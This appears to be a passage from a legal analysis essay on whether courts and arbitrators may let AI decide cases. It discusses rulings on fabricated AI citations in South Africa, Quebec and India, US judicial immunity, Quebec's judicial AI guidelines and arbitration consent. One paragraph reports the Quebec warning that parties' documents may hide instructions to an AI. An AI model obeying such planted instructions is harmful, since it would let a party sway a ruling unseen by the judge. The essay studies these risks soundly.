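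*The right to a human judge*, a commentary by the law firm Webber Wentzel, notes that Opperman's remark isn't binding but argues that the constitution does contain such a right. One of its arguments is that the constitution allows any suitably qualified "woman or man" to become a judicial officer. This wording is a better textual basis for requiring a human judge, though it gives no reason for the requirement. The drafters in the 1990s presumably chose it to include women rather than to rule out machines.

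Opperman reconsidered the case using real law and upheld the order. Lawyers on both sides had accepted that the errors didn't make the order void. Opperman also referred the acting judge's conduct to the body that regulates South African lawyers, according to LSSA's *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026).

Four weeks earlier, India's Supreme Court had adopted a stricter rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which Opperman quotes. Courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota" of fake or hallucinated material enters the process, whether or not it affected the result. In American terms, this makes fake precedents a structural error, whereas Opperman treated them as potentially harmless. Accuracy in the individual case can't justify the Indian rule, because the rule also cancels correct decisions, though it may make judges more careful in later ones. The court also said that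 its ruling had no bearing on the rightful use of AI, so the rule isn't a ban on AI.

The father's lawyers suspected AI only because the citations were wrong. If the system had cited real cases correctly, they would have found nothing. Judges' deliberations are secret, and Webber Wentzel notes that official guidance in England and New Zealand doesn't generally oblige judges to disclose their use of AI. Some do so voluntarily. Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, said in a ruling that AI had summarised documents for him but that the judgement applied was "entirely mine", according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. Without a duty to disclose, a ban on letting AI decide will become harder to enforce as AI makes fewer mistakes. Press reports cited by Webber Wentzel say that a draft policy in South Africa would make judges disclose any material contribution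 by generative AI.

In the United States, a party may be unable to sue a judge for relying wholly on AI to issue a ruling, even with proof. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a state judge in a federal court in Nevada, alleging that she had done this in his case. He argued that judicial immunity didn't protect her from the lawsuit because a ruling made without human thought wasn't a judicial act. In August 2026 the federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed his claim because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function. Volokh, writing in Reason, explains that the state judge would be immune even if the allegation were true, but that the man could still raise it on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

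The decision therefore doesn't permit judges to let AI decide. Courts grant judges immunity largely to protect their independence, since judges might avoid unpopular rulings if the losing party could sue. If the allegation in this case is true, immunity also protects a judge who gave up her independent judgement to a machine.

### "However sophisticated"

Quebec's courts have made the broadest statement that judging belongs to humans. Their guidelines of 31 August 2026, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, bar judges from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI, however sophisticated it is. The courts say that AI has no judgement or conscience, can't understand the human context of a case and is accountable to nobody. They describe judging as an exercise of moral responsibility that requires respect for dignity. The rule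 can't rest on accuracy, because a sufficiently accurate system would then qualify. The courts also list judicial independence among the values that the guidelines protect, but they don't argue that a machine couldn't be independent.

Despite this firm language, the guidelines are recommendations. They allow a judge to consider using AI for a few secondary tasks, such as preparing a chronology or a strictly descriptive summary of testimony. The summary may report what someone said and in what order, but the tool may not select what is relevant or credible. This limit is hard to follow because a one-page summary of a day's testimony has to leave most of it out, and leaving out a sentence implies that it doesn't matter much.

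Two of the precautions seem more useful. The first is an item on an optional checklist about whether the judge completed an analysis before consulting the tool. The Colombian judge had done so, but the Nevada referee does not. Shi and colleagues' experiment gives this precaution some support. The second is the guidelines' warning that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the AI. This warning concerns independence, because a party could use such instructions to influence the ruling without the judge noticing.

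### Which decisions should people keep?

Vos would let machines decide much more than Quebec's courts would. He expects programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges do. One example, which he takes from a French legal think tank, is calculating personal injury compensation, which is fairly mechanical for a system that has every relevant recent award.

He would have humans decide final appeals about basic legal rights and develop legal principles as society changes. He thinks humans will have to help people understand and accept machines' decisions, and that justice depends on public confidence as much as on precise outcomes. Another reason he gives is that people will still need lawyers to explain complicated matters.

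Vos has conceded that AI can decide routine cases accurately, so his argument for human judges in those cases has to rest on something else. On final appeals, he argues that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court's final decision is that person's last chance to challenge it. This shows that the last check has to be good, but it favours a human judge only if humans are better at catching the first AI's errors or harder for the government to control. Vos mentions the second issue but leaves it open, calling it a "massively difficult question" whether a machine could ever be an independent or impartial tribunal under European human rights law.

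Vos's point about developing the law doesn't depend on accuracy or control. When a court changes a legal principle, there may be no correct answer for a machine to predict, and the people who will live under the new principle have some claim to have humans choose it. His point about confidence is less durable, because he himself says that younger people are less hostile than older lawyers to the idea of a machine deciding their disputes.

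He also says that people should give up human judges only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after careful debate and new legislation. Yet he predicts that parties' acceptance of machine decisions will "rapidly become automatic" because the machines will be quicker and cheaper. People who accept decisions automatically are unlikely to have thought about what they are giving up.

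### Can consent replace a condition of fairness?

In arbitration, the parties already choose who will decide, and they can opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. In a recent Quebec dispute, the parties chose a human arbitrator, but an AI seems to have decided instead.

A care home in Montreal claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had places available but received no payment. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the home missed a deadline. In the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Sheehan found that none of the legal authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning existed. He inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result, and he annulled the award.

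In Quebec a court that reviews an arbitral award may not ask whether it is correct. Even a surprising or legally fragile award stands. Sheehan had also rejected the argument that enforcing the deadline was contrary to public order, so a new arbitrator might reach the same result. He gave four reasons for requiring the arbitrator to write the decision himself:

- the parties had chosen him, from a list of ten names
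- writing out reasons helps a decision-maker to notice mistakes
- an arbitrator must keep deliberations secret
- the public must be able to trust arbitration

The duty of secrecy is the closest of these to independence. Sheehan quoted an earlier ruling that an award must reflect the opinion of the arbitrators alone, even if the outsider who influences them has no interest in the outcome. Accuracy also matters, though less directly. Sheehan had to consider whether the breach affected the award, and he thought checking the sources might have changed the arbitrator's mind. He added that a minor use of AI, or a less important false citation, might not justify annulment.

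If the parties had named an AI system in their contract, they couldn't have complained of being denied the decision-maker they chose. In that respect, the ruling protects their consent rather than a right to a human judge.

Parties can waive several conditions of fairness. Those who choose arbitration usually give up an appeal on the merits, which raises the risk that an error goes uncorrected. They can also agree to do without a hearing or written reasons. Impartiality is harder to waive. The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest let parties accept some arbitrators with connections to one side, after full disclosure, but not an arbitrator who is also a party.

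Consent takes away a party's grounds for complaining about a defect in the arbitration, but only if the party knew what it was accepting. It doesn't make an arbitrator with a stake in the outcome impartial, or a wrong decision accurate. Two companies might knowingly accept that an AI arbitrator will make mistakes in 5 percent of cases, but they can't knowingly accept a tendency to favour suppliers that no auditor has found. At most they can accept the general risk of hidden tendencies, which is fairer if neither company knows which side the system is likely to favour.

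For their consent to count, the parties also need a reasonable alternative to the AI judge. Suppose Nevada offered a worker an AI ruling today or a human hearing in nine months. A worker with rent due on Friday would probably choose the AI ruling. If the human hearing is slow because the state won't pay for enough referees, the worker's consent is a weak justification for using the AI judge. Vos recognises that large backlogs may lead courts to use machine decisions in cases unsuited to them.

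Sometimes the people a decision affects most can't consent to how it is made. Quebec doesn't allow arbitration of family matters or of disputes about a person's legal status and capacity. In *FJL v TGO*, Opperman described the dispute about schooling as an investigation into the children's best interests rather than an ordinary contest between their parents. Even if both parents had agreed to an AI judge, the children could complain if it sent them to the wrong school.
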